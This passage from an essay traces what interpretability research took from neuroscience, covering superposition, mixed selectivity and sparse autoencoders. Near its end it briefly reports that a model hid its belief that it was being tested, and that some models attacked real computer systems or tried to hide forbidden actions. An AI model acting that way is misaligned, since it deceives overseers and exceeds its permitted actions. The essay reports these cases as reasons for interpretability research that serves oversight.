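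Rigotti's group estimated this dimension from recordings of monkeys' prefrontal neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the dimension reached the maximum the task allowed once the researchers had enlarged the population by resampling. It stayed below that maximum in a simulated population of purely selective neurons with the same noise. The dimension also fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which is suggestive but doesn't show that the fall caused the mistakes.

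Later experiments came closer to the textbook example. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to decide which way to turn, an XOR problem. Neurons that mixed memory and vision nonlinearly encoded the answer, and a relatively small number of them were enough to represent it accurately. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found such neurons more often in monkeys' prefrontal cortex than in their parietal cortex (*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*). According to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020), mixing can also make a code more resistant to noise, even if no task requires the combination.

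But random connections can produce mixed selectivity. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) simulated a network with random, fixed internal connections and found that, on average, 99.9% of its 1,000 neurons had mixed selectivity by a standard statistical test. Finding mixed neurons in an animal is therefore weak evidence that they arose through learning or evolution because they were useful.

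### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers saw mixed selectivity as a nuisance. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, traces the modern discussion to this and similar observations. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and called such neurons polysemantic. A network's algorithm is harder to read from the connections between its neurons if the same neuron responds to both cats and cars.

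One explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network was trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then restore the list.

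Take three features and two neurons. Give the features directions *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to each other. The product *w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ of any two different directions is then −½. If the features have values *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, none of them negative, the neurons hold

*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃

To read feature *i*, the network computes ReLU(*w*ᵢ·*h*). What comes out depends on how many features are active:

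| True values | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The ReLU recovers a single active feature exactly because it removes the negative interference. When two features are equally active, it returns each at half its value, and when one is much weaker than the other, it can return zero for the weaker one. A better decoder could recover both, since each point in the plane lies between only one pair of directions. When all three features are equally active, however, *h* is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

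Such collisions matter less when the features are rarer. If each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active half the time, half of all inputs contain at least two. Elhage and colleagues found that a network trained to represent five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important when the features were usually active, but kept more when they were rare. Language models have many rare features to store. For example, the researchers pointed out that models contain information about several of them, although their names presumably account for much less than one word fragment in a million.

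"Toy Models of Superposition" states that it demonstrates superposition only in toy models. It gives safety as the reason to undo superposition in real models. If researchers could list every feature in a network, they might be able to show that certain harmful computations don't occur in it. Most of the effort has since gone into finding the features with learned dictionaries.

A polysemantic neuron doesn't by itself show that a network uses superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and the features don't interfere with each other. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), polysemantic neurons appeared even in a network with fewer features than neurons. The paper attributes this to there being many more possible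 overlapping codes than separate ones, which makes training more likely to arrive at an overlapping code. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much comes from other causes like these.

### Are mixed selectivity and superposition the same thing?

He and colleagues describe mixed selectivity as a notion similar to polysemanticity that neuroscientists had long studied. In both cases, a recording from one neuron shows it responding to several things, but the theories concern different problems. Mixed selectivity in Rigotti's sense expands a representation. In the XOR example, three neurons carry two variables, and the extra dimension lets a linear readout implement more rules. Superposition compresses a representation, as in the 120-degree example, where fitting three features into two neurons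 saves space but causes interference.

The toy model and Rigotti's argument also depend on different kinds of mixing. The toy model's neurons hold weighted sums of features, and the nonlinearity comes afterwards, in the readout. Rigotti argues that weighted sums add nothing for a linear readout, and that only nonlinear combinations such as *ab* help. An interpretability researcher might well call the *ab* neuron monosemantic, since it detects only the two cues together. The mixed neurons in the mouse experiment were of this sort, each preferring a single type of trial.

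Whether a neuron is mixed depends partly on the list of features one starts with. Elhage and colleagues discuss four shapes in four colours, where one can treat "red triangle" as a single feature or as two that occur together. If the list contains only "red" and "triangle", a neuron that responds to red triangles looks mixed.

So mixed selectivity and superposition are different phenomena that can produce the same recording, and a network can have both. Researchers in each field still knew things that would have helped those in the other.

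Neuroscientists could have warned that a list of elementary features may leave out something a network uses to compute. Reducing the XOR population to *a* and *b*, for example, would name both variables correctly but omit the neuron that makes the answer readable. Mixing also has a drawback. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma showed in 2015 that, when neurons average their inputs, mixing can hinder recovery of the individual stimuli more than halving the neurons' responsiveness would. Their result covers linear and unbiased readouts, so it doesn't rule out the ReLU trick, but it distinguishes classifying combinations from recovering their parts, two goals that are easy to confuse.

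The random-network baseline applies to artificial networks too. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result that a simple readout from a suitable random layer can detect whether any two features occur together, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. Detecting such a combination in a trained model therefore doesn't show that the model learned it or uses it.

Neuroscientists could have learned from interpretability research to pay attention to how often features occur together. Elhage and colleagues made this central to their theory of superposition and said they had not found the same emphasis in the neuroscience they had read. Superposition needs a great many features that are usually absent. In most laboratory tasks, a few variables each take some value on every trial, so an experiment with two cues could hardly detect superposition.

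Neuroscientists' preference for linear readouts could also make them miss superposed features. If a single neuron's activity is *x*₁ − *x*₂, where the two features are independent and equally likely to be present, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare.

### Training networks to be less selective

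Both theories leave open whether a network needs selective neurons at all. Earlier studies had removed selective units from trained networks, with conflicting results. That method can only test a network that has already learned to rely on those units, so Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos changed the training itself in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020). They were then at Facebook AI Research, and both had worked in neuroscience, Leavitt on ensembles of neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex.

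For each unit they took the class of images with the highest average activation, *μ*max, and the average over all other classes, *μ*rest. Their selectivity index is

SI = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

A unit scores 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit whose average activation is 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. During training, the researchers added the network's mean index, multiplied by a weight *α*, to the quantity being optimized, so that a positive *α* rewarded selectivity and a negative *α* penalized it.

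An 18-layer image classifier trained normally had a mean selectivity index of 0.35 and classified 51.6% of test images correctly. With a moderate penalty on selectivity, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Accuracy was back to its normal level when the index reached about a third of its original value, and only stronger penalties pushed it below normal. In a second network, on an easier set of images, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, and at the largest weight the first network's accuracy dropped to about 25%.

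The network's selectivity might have just moved from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity had mostly fallen too. The last two convolutional layers were an exception, where it changed little. That makes sense, because a classifier has to separate the classes by the time it produces its output.

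These experiments show that an image classifier can do without much class selectivity in its units. They provide less evidence about normally trained networks, which may still use their selective units, because training with a penalty produces a different network.

Another, more specific reply is that a neuron can be selective for a feature without being selective for a class. A perfect curve detector would respond to clocks, cups and car wheels, so it could score close to 0 on the class index, and a penalty on that index would create little pressure to remove it. Leavitt and Morcos accept this distinction. They cite a study in which orientation-selective units were associated with better performance, and say that orientation is far less abstract than an object's class. I think the reply succeeds as a defence of the curve research, but it doesn't justify picking out important neurons by the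 class they prefer.

The same two researchers generalized this lesson in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They argued that attractive pictures and neurons with nameable meanings had persuaded people too easily, using saliency maps and single-neuron studies as their examples. They advised researchers to "question their 'wow'", quantify their claims, test explanations on human users and, above all, state hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

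They showed how by improving one hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some wouldn't show that they contribute to the network's function. A better version predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing curve neurons lowers accuracy most on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, in which case silencing a curve direction that runs across many neurons should lower accuracy more. Because this proposal treats features and classes separately, it answers much of the objection to their own experiment.

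### How much came from neuroscience

Interpretability researchers borrowed the practice of measuring selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos describe it as "imported from neuroscience" and cite Barlow among its sources. Researchers also borrowed the comparison with concept cells, which appeared in the article on CLIP 16 years after Quiroga's recordings. OpenAI had announced CLIP only two months before the article, so the team could hardly have made the comparison with that network sooner.

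Polysemanticity is at most a partial reinvention. Researchers studying image networks noticed independently that neurons respond to several things, and *Zoom In* came seven years after Rigotti's paper. Elhage and colleagues trace superposition to work on word embeddings, in which the vector for a word with several senses is roughly a sum of vectors for each sense, and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. When they compare their work with neuroscience, they discuss local, sparse and distributed codes but not mixed selectivity.

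Warnings against relying on single neurons reached interpretability research faster. Morcos brought them with him from neuroscience, and his 2018 study of deleted neurons came five years after Rigotti's paper. Interpretability researchers neglected the positive half of the argument, that mixed selectivity can be useful. Eleven years after Rigotti's paper, He and colleagues were still recommending that idea to them.

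More recent papers treat brains and artificial networks together, sometimes too quickly. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) suggests that packing many features into few neurons may help explain the success of both. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes that both operate in superposition and offers mixed selectivity as part of the evidence, but neurons can have mixed selectivity even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. The paper also notes that some kinds of tuning, such as face selectivity, recur across individuals and species. This is a difficulty for its approach because it suggests that brains reserve neurons for certain important features. The paper tested its predictions only on artificial vision networks, so whether they hold for brain recordings remains open.

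## Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

If a network's features lie along directions that mix many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing beforehand what they represent. Since 2023, many have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this. The idea comes from a model of the visual cortex that Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then psychologists at Cornell University, published in 1996. Interpretability researchers changed the method, and two of their choices caused problems that sparse coding researchers would have recognized.

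### The 1996 model

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether units like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells would appear in any system that describes natural images accurately while keeping most of its units quiet. They assumed that a small patch of an image, *x*, is roughly a weighted sum of template pictures:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

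The templates *d* are the same for every image, and together they form a dictionary. The weights *a*, called coefficients, differ from image to image. Each coefficient stands for the activity of one model neuron. The system looks for the templates and coefficients that minimize

*E* = ½‖*x* − (*a*₁*d*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ)‖² + *λ*(*S*(*a*₁) + … + *S*(*a*ₙ))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and *λ* sets its weight. The factor ½ only simplifies the arithmetic. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, |*a*|, log(1 + *a*²) and −exp(−*a*²), with similar results. All three favour a few large coefficients over many small ones. For example, the pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42.

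Learning alternates between two steps. With the dictionary held fixed, the system finds the coefficients for a patch by letting them change until they settle:

d*a*ᵢ/d*t* = *d*ᵢ·*x* − Σⱼ(*d*ᵢ·*d*ⱼ)*a*ⱼ − *λS*′(*a*ᵢ)

The term *d*ᵢ·*x* raises a coefficient if its template matches the image. The sum in the middle lowers it to the extent that the active templates already account for that match. The last term applies the penalty. After every hundred patches, the system moves each template in the dictionary slightly towards the error that remained while its coefficient was active.

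Olshausen and Field ran this procedure on 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, starting with 192 random templates. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the templates had become short striped patches, each confined to one position and one orientation. The researchers then mapped the model neurons with single spots of light, as a physiologist would, and got receptive fields that looked much like the templates. On average, these fields were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real simple cells.

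Principal component analysis, the obvious alternative, produced nothing similar. Its components spread over the whole patch and looked the same for noise with the same spectrum as natural images, so they did not reflect edges. The researchers also tested their own procedure on artificial images built from known parts, and it recovered the parts, even ones that overlapped.

The result shows that accuracy and sparseness are enough to produce edge-like filters, but it does not show that the cortex arrives at them in the same way. Olshausen and Field thought that several other learning algorithms based on similar principles could probably do as well, and they did not explain direction selectivity or the behaviour of later visual neurons.

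### What an autoencoder changes

A sparse autoencoder has the same aim. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, set the two methods side by side. The autoencoder first turns an input *x* into coefficients and then turns the coefficients back into an approximation of *x*:

encoder: *a* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

decoder: *x̂* = *W*_d*a* + *b*_d

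loss: ½‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*a*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ|)

The columns of *W*_d are the dictionary. Researchers usually fix each column's length at 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by doubling a column and halving its coefficient, without making the coefficients any sparser. Olshausen and Field had the same problem, and kept adjusting the lengths of their templates to hold each coefficient's variance steady.

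Sparse autoencoders differ from sparse coding mainly in how they find the coefficients. Sparse coding solves a new optimization problem for every input. The autoencoder learns one fixed calculation during training and applies it to each input in a single pass, which takes far less computation when there are billions of inputs. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the work done in training is spread over all later uses. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls an SAE "an amortized approximation to sparse coding".

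Neuroscientists had also wanted to avoid the repeated optimization. Geadah, Barello and colleagues list it and the neglect of uncertainty as the original model's two key limitations. They instead propose a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to infer probable causes of its input.

Interpretability research also changed the data and the purpose of sparse coding. Olshausen and Field applied it to pictures to model the brain, and the coefficients were their theory of what neurons do. Interpretability researchers apply it to the activations of a network's own neurons to analyze the network, and the coefficients are supposed to be features that those neurons represent jointly.

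This also removed a check on the results. Olshausen and Field could compare their templates with receptive fields that physiologists had measured, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with.

### From word senses to Claude

Language researchers were the first to apply sparse coding to representations that software had learned. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used it to convert word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language programs, into longer, sparser vectors that people could interpret more easily. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues then expressed each word vector as a combination of at most five of about 2,000 "discourse atoms", and found that the atoms for an ambiguous word tended to match its different senses. They cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and mentioned that neuroscientists often used the method.

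In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues built SPINE, a system that applies a sparse autoencoder to word vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it, along with half a dozen later papers, as evidence that language researchers had long been interested in sparse encoding before the mechanistic interpretability community took it up.

*Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*, by Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen himself and Yann LeCun, brought sparse coding to modern language models in 2021. It decomposed BERT's internal vectors into "transformer factors". Some factors separated the senses of a single word, while others responded to patterns across a sentence or to longer-range structure. The paper kept the older procedure of optimizing the coefficients separately for each vector.

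The paper had little immediate influence on mechanistic interpretability researchers. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report, *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from known features and tried to recover those features with what they called sparse coding. Contrary to some of their expectations, a one-layer autoencoder with a penalty on absolute values was enough. Their results for a real language model were incomplete, and they said they were publishing quickly so that others could start using the method. Millidge had earlier worked on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain processes its inputs.

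Two groups scaled the method up in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, trained SAEs on small language models from the Pythia family and found that the features were easier to interpret than single neurons or principal components. They name the interim report as their motivation, cite Yun's paper, and refer to Olshausen and Field for the method and its use on the visual cortex. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into thousands of features. Bricken knew the neuroscience first-hand, having published a paper with Olshausen earlier that year on how sparse representations arise in networks trained on noisy data.

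The Anthropic results set off what Saphra and Wiegreffe call a "flurry" of work. By mid-2024, researchers at OpenAI had trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, and Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet's. In the Claude autoencoder, single features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures. Some features concerned deception, bias or dangerous content, which made the method clearly relevant to AI safety.

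### Shrinkage

The penalty that makes coefficients sparse also makes them too small. Suppose that a single dictionary direction is present with a true coefficient of 1, and that *λ* is 0.2. The system minimizes

½(1 − *a*)² + 0.2|*a*|

whose slope for positive *a* is *a* − 1 + 0.2. This is zero at *a* = 0.8, so the method estimates the coefficient at 0.8. Any true coefficient above 0.2 loses the same 0.2, and anything smaller becomes zero. Weak features suffer most. One with a true strength of 0.3 comes out at 0.1, a third of its size.

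More training can't correct this, because 0.8 minimizes the loss. An encoder with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.2 produces it exactly.

Statisticians knew about this effect. In the same year as Olshausen and Field's paper, Robert Tibshirani introduced the penalty on absolute values to regression under the name "lasso", whose first *s* stands for "shrinkage". Olshausen and Field used a different penalty, log(1 + *a*²), for their main result on natural images, and pointed out that it bears more heavily on weak coefficients than on strong ones. With *λ* again at 0.2, a true coefficient of 10 loses 0.2 under the absolute-value penalty but only about 0.04 under the logarithmic one. The drawback is that the logarithmic penalty never sets a weak coefficient to exactly zero. A true value of 0.1 becomes about 0.07, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff below which coefficients count as zero.

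Interpretability researchers adopted the absolute-value penalty and noticed its effect soon after they began to use SAEs widely. Benjamin Wright and Sharkey described it in early 2024 as "feature suppression" and proposed readjusting the coefficients after training. In April 2024 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the gated SAE, whose encoder has two parts. One part determines which features are present, and the penalty applies only to this part. The other estimates each feature's strength. In the example above, the first part would switch the feature on and the second could return 1.0. The new design needed about half as many active features for the same quality of reconstruction.

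Other fixes followed within months. A JumpReLU autoencoder leaves coefficients above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty counts active features regardless of their size. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients, an idea that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took from the k-sparse autoencoders of 2013.

### Missing competition

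Take two dictionary directions of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, so that *d*₁·*d*₂ = ½, and an input that contains only the first, *x* = *d*₁. Cunningham and colleagues used tied weights, meaning that the encoder measures how well the input matches the same directions that the decoder uses. Without a bias, such an encoder gives

*a*₁ = ReLU(*d*₁·*x*) = 1 and *a*₂ = ReLU(*d*₂·*x*) = 0.5

The second feature is absent but seems to be present at half strength. A negative bias would suppress this false signal, but it would also suppress real but weak signals.

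Iterative inference removes it. The table shows Olshausen and Field's equation applied to the same input, with *λ* = 0.2, an absolute-value penalty and no negative coefficients. Each step moves the coefficients by half the change the equation gives.

| Step | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
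| 5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0 |

At first both coefficients grow, because both directions match the input. As the first grows, it accounts for more of what the second was responding to, and the second dies away. The first stops at 0.8 because of shrinkage. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) derived a prediction about the brain from this competition. When there are more templates than input dimensions, the code uses only those needed to represent the input, so the model neurons' responses to images become slightly nonlinear. Olshausen and Field thought this might explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had found in simple cells.

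An encoder with its own weights, such as the one Bricken and colleagues used, can solve the example with two directions. It reads the second feature along a line at right angles to *d*₁, where *d*₁ contributes nothing. But this fails once there are more directions than dimensions. In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and at most two are active at once. To read the first feature correctly, the encoder needs a weighting at right angles to the second direction when the second feature is also active, and at right angles to the third direction when the third is. No nonzero weighting in the plane is at right angles to both.

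O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version of this. In their setting, each input combines at most *K* of *N* features, where *K* is at least 2. A system compresses these inputs into *M* dimensions, which is fewer than *N* but enough for exact recovery to be possible in principle. An encoder that applies one set of weights and one simple nonlinearity can't recover all such inputs. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder falls short of the best possible sparse code.

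They also measured it on artificial data with 16 features, three of them active at a time, in 8 dimensions. Sparse coding recovered the true coefficients over 10% better than an SAE did, by a measure based on correlation. Its advantage was largest where theory predicts that recovery is possible.

Their results on a real model were less favourable to the old method. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features each on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small. One used an ordinary SAE encoder, another used an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and the third used 100 steps of iterative inference in the style of Olshausen and Field. They then scored 500 features from each dictionary by a method similar to Bills's, using descriptions written by a language model. The SAE and the iterative method both had a median score of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect, while the encoder with the hidden layer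 scored 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tuned the iterative method for this scale, so it may do better with tuning. Still, the experiment is no evidence that interpretability researchers would have found clearer features by following the 1996 procedure more closely.

According to O'Neill and colleagues, Bricken's group chose the simple encoder because they feared that a more powerful one might extract features that the language model itself doesn't use. A network's next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it might not be able to use a feature that takes a hundred steps to infer. O'Neill and colleagues find this too restrictive, because the model itself took several rounds of computation to produce the activations. To settle the question, someone would have to test whether features that only a strong encoder can find affect what the model does next.

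Machine learning researchers had dealt with the trade-off between speed and competition long before. In 2010 Karol Gregor and LeCun built fast encoders that imitate a few steps of iterative inference, including a learned version of the overlap term. Turning the steps of an algorithm into the layers of a network is called unrolling, and neuroscientists have used it on brain recordings. Ba describes one such method, DUNL, which separated the responses of dopamine neurons into parts that track how valuable a stimulus is and how much it stands out.

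In 2025 Valérie Costa, Ba, his collaborator Bahareh Tolooshams and others applied the idea to SAEs. Their version unrolls matching pursuit, a signal-processing method from 1993. It selects the direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. For the input *d*₁ it assigns 1 to the first direction and leaves no remainder for the second, which avoids both the false 0.5 and the shrinkage. But because the method is greedy, it can initially assign too much to one direction. If both directions are present at strength 1, each matches the input at 1.5, so the method initially assigns 1.5 to whichever it picks first.

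### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

An autoencoder starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations with different seeds. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The older autoencoders with an absolute-value penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even at equal sparsity, so researchers who had switched to TopK to avoid shrinkage may have ended up with less consistent dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose advised treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as the complete list of features that a model uses.

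A feature that one run finds and another misses may still be useful, since it may correspond to something real. But these differences between runs are a serious problem for anyone hoping to rule out harmful computations by listing every feature.

Brain-imaging researchers knew the problem from independent component analysis, a close relative of sparse coding that also gives different results from different starting points. In 2003 Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen published ICASSO, software that runs the analysis many times, groups similar components and shows which ones recur. Interpretability researchers could have adopted this precaution in 2023 with some extra computing. Bricken's group did compare dictionaries from two separately trained language models and found many matching features, but few later studies reported how many of their features reappeared when the seed changed.

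Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They suppose that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that a dictionary recovers the most common ones first, while larger dictionaries also recover rarer ones. If so, large dictionaries should contain most of what small ones do, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. They confirmed these predictions for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. They also found that large enough dictionaries keep a broad feature along with its narrower variants, whereas earlier researchers had often seen broad features split up and disappear as dictionaries grew.

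The two results are compatible. Peng's group varied the size and the training texts, while Paulo and Belrose varied the seed, and "many" features can be shared even if most are unstable. The theory can be tested by checking whether the features that recur across seeds are mostly the frequent ones, as it suggests they should be. Rare features matter a good deal for safety, however, because a model may seldom have occasion to deceive anyone, and the features involved in deception would then be rare.

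### Comparisons with simpler methods

Early in 2025 several groups compared SAEs with methods that take less compute, and the SAEs did badly. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built a benchmark called AxBench to test how well different methods detect a concept in a model's activations and how well they steer its output towards that concept. Subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it gave a better detector than SAEs did. For steering, asking the model in a prompt worked best.

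Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested whether SAE features help in difficult conditions. They trained classifiers on 113 datasets, some with very few examples, some with wrong labels or unbalanced classes, and some where the test data differed from the training data. SAE features sometimes did better than ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

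The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, whose researchers had developed the gated and JumpReLU designs, built classifiers to detect harmful requests. Those that used raw activations did better than those restricted to SAE features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that by December the team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether, towards problems where it could measure progress directly. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that they had spent most of 2024 on SAEs and learned little in the first half of that time. He attributed this to weak measures of success.

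An earlier hint came in 2023, when David Klindt and colleagues studied image networks with K-means, a simple method that sorts activations into groups. O'Neill and colleagues, whose paper Klindt co-wrote, report that K-means beat SAEs on quantitative measures of interpretability.

Kenny Peng and colleagues replied to the negative results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). All the unfavourable tests begin with a concept that somebody has already named and illustrated with labelled examples, so a method that learns from those labels has an obvious advantage over an SAE, which never sees them. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody knows what to look for. The same group had used them to find properties of headlines, reviews and political speeches that predict clicks, ratings and the speaker's party. In InceptionV1, Liv Gorton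 (2024) used SAEs to find curve detectors at orientations missing among the single neurons.

The reply is right about what the tests measured, but accepting it means giving up part of the original hope. If an SAE had isolated the feature a model uses to recognize harmful requests, a classifier built on that feature should have done better on unfamiliar prompts than one that could rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. It did worse, so either the dictionary lacked the right feature or the model has no single feature of that kind.

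### SAEs in 2026

Researchers still use SAEs as one tool among several. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) said that SAEs had taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because experts still have to interpret their complicated output. A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as valuable and presented a variant that averages over a whole conversation turn.

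The alternative it proposed there is also an autoencoder, but its bottleneck is readable text instead of sparse coefficients. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Reconstruction error is still the measure of success, as in 1996. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their main findings by other means.

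Some researchers now doubt that models need dictionaries at all. The polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1 persuaded Cammarata and much of the field to look for hidden features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that those neurons resulted mostly from flaws in the network's design and from weak tools. In a network of the same size with ordinary architectural improvements, he finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are also sparse and can be described concisely. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, but if it holds up, SAEs address a problem that better-designed networks mostly don't have.

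Much of the enthusiasm for SAEs began at Anthropic, where the interpretability team's main aim had long been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Doing this completely has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, so investigators need to know soon what a model was thinking when it acted. Translating activations into text is also proving more tractable than full decomposition.

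### How much reading would have helped

Interpretability researchers borrowed sparse coding. The objective is nearly the same, and the founding papers of 2023 lead back through a chain of citations to Olshausen and Field. Olshausen himself helped apply the method to a transformer. The lag from 1996 to the first use meant to explain a network, in 2021, is 25 years. Counting the work on word vectors would reduce it to 19, but that work mainly aimed to improve the vectors. BERT appeared only in 2018, so Olshausen and his co-authors applied the method to transformers about as soon as there was a well-known one to study.

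Warnings about the method reached interpretability research separately from the method itself, and later. The gated SAE, which repaired shrinkage, came 28 years after Tibshirani's paper, and the proof by O'Neill and colleagues, which analysed the missing competition, came 27 years after Olshausen and Field's second paper. Counted from the interim report of December 2022, however, the repair took interpretability researchers about 16 months and the analysis two years.

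Reading the neuroscience earlier would therefore have saved perhaps a year of work on shrinkage, spread over several teams, though any textbook on the lasso would have helped as much. It would have saved less work on competition between features, because Bricken's group had reasons to choose a simple encoder and iterative inference did not produce clearer features in GPT-2. Routinely comparing autoencoders trained from different seeds would have taken few resources and might have tempered claims about complete inventories of features two years sooner.

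SAE researchers' most wasteful mistake was to spend so long improving reconstruction and sparsity before testing whether the features were useful. Sparse coding offered no ready-made test for language models, but in a three-page paper Olshausen and Field had compared their method with a simpler one, tried it on data with known structure, and checked the results against other people's measurements. No one in interpretability or neuroscience can yet answer the question Ba asks about SAEs and his own method for brain recordings: "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?"

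## Lesions and ablation

A neuron may respond reliably to faces, or an autoencoder's feature to deception, without affecting what the system does next. To find out whether a part matters, researchers in both fields remove it and see what goes wrong. Neuroscientists call the damage a lesion, and interpretability researchers usually call the removal an ablation. Neurologists were arguing about this reasoning long before artificial networks existed.

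### From Broca to double dissociation

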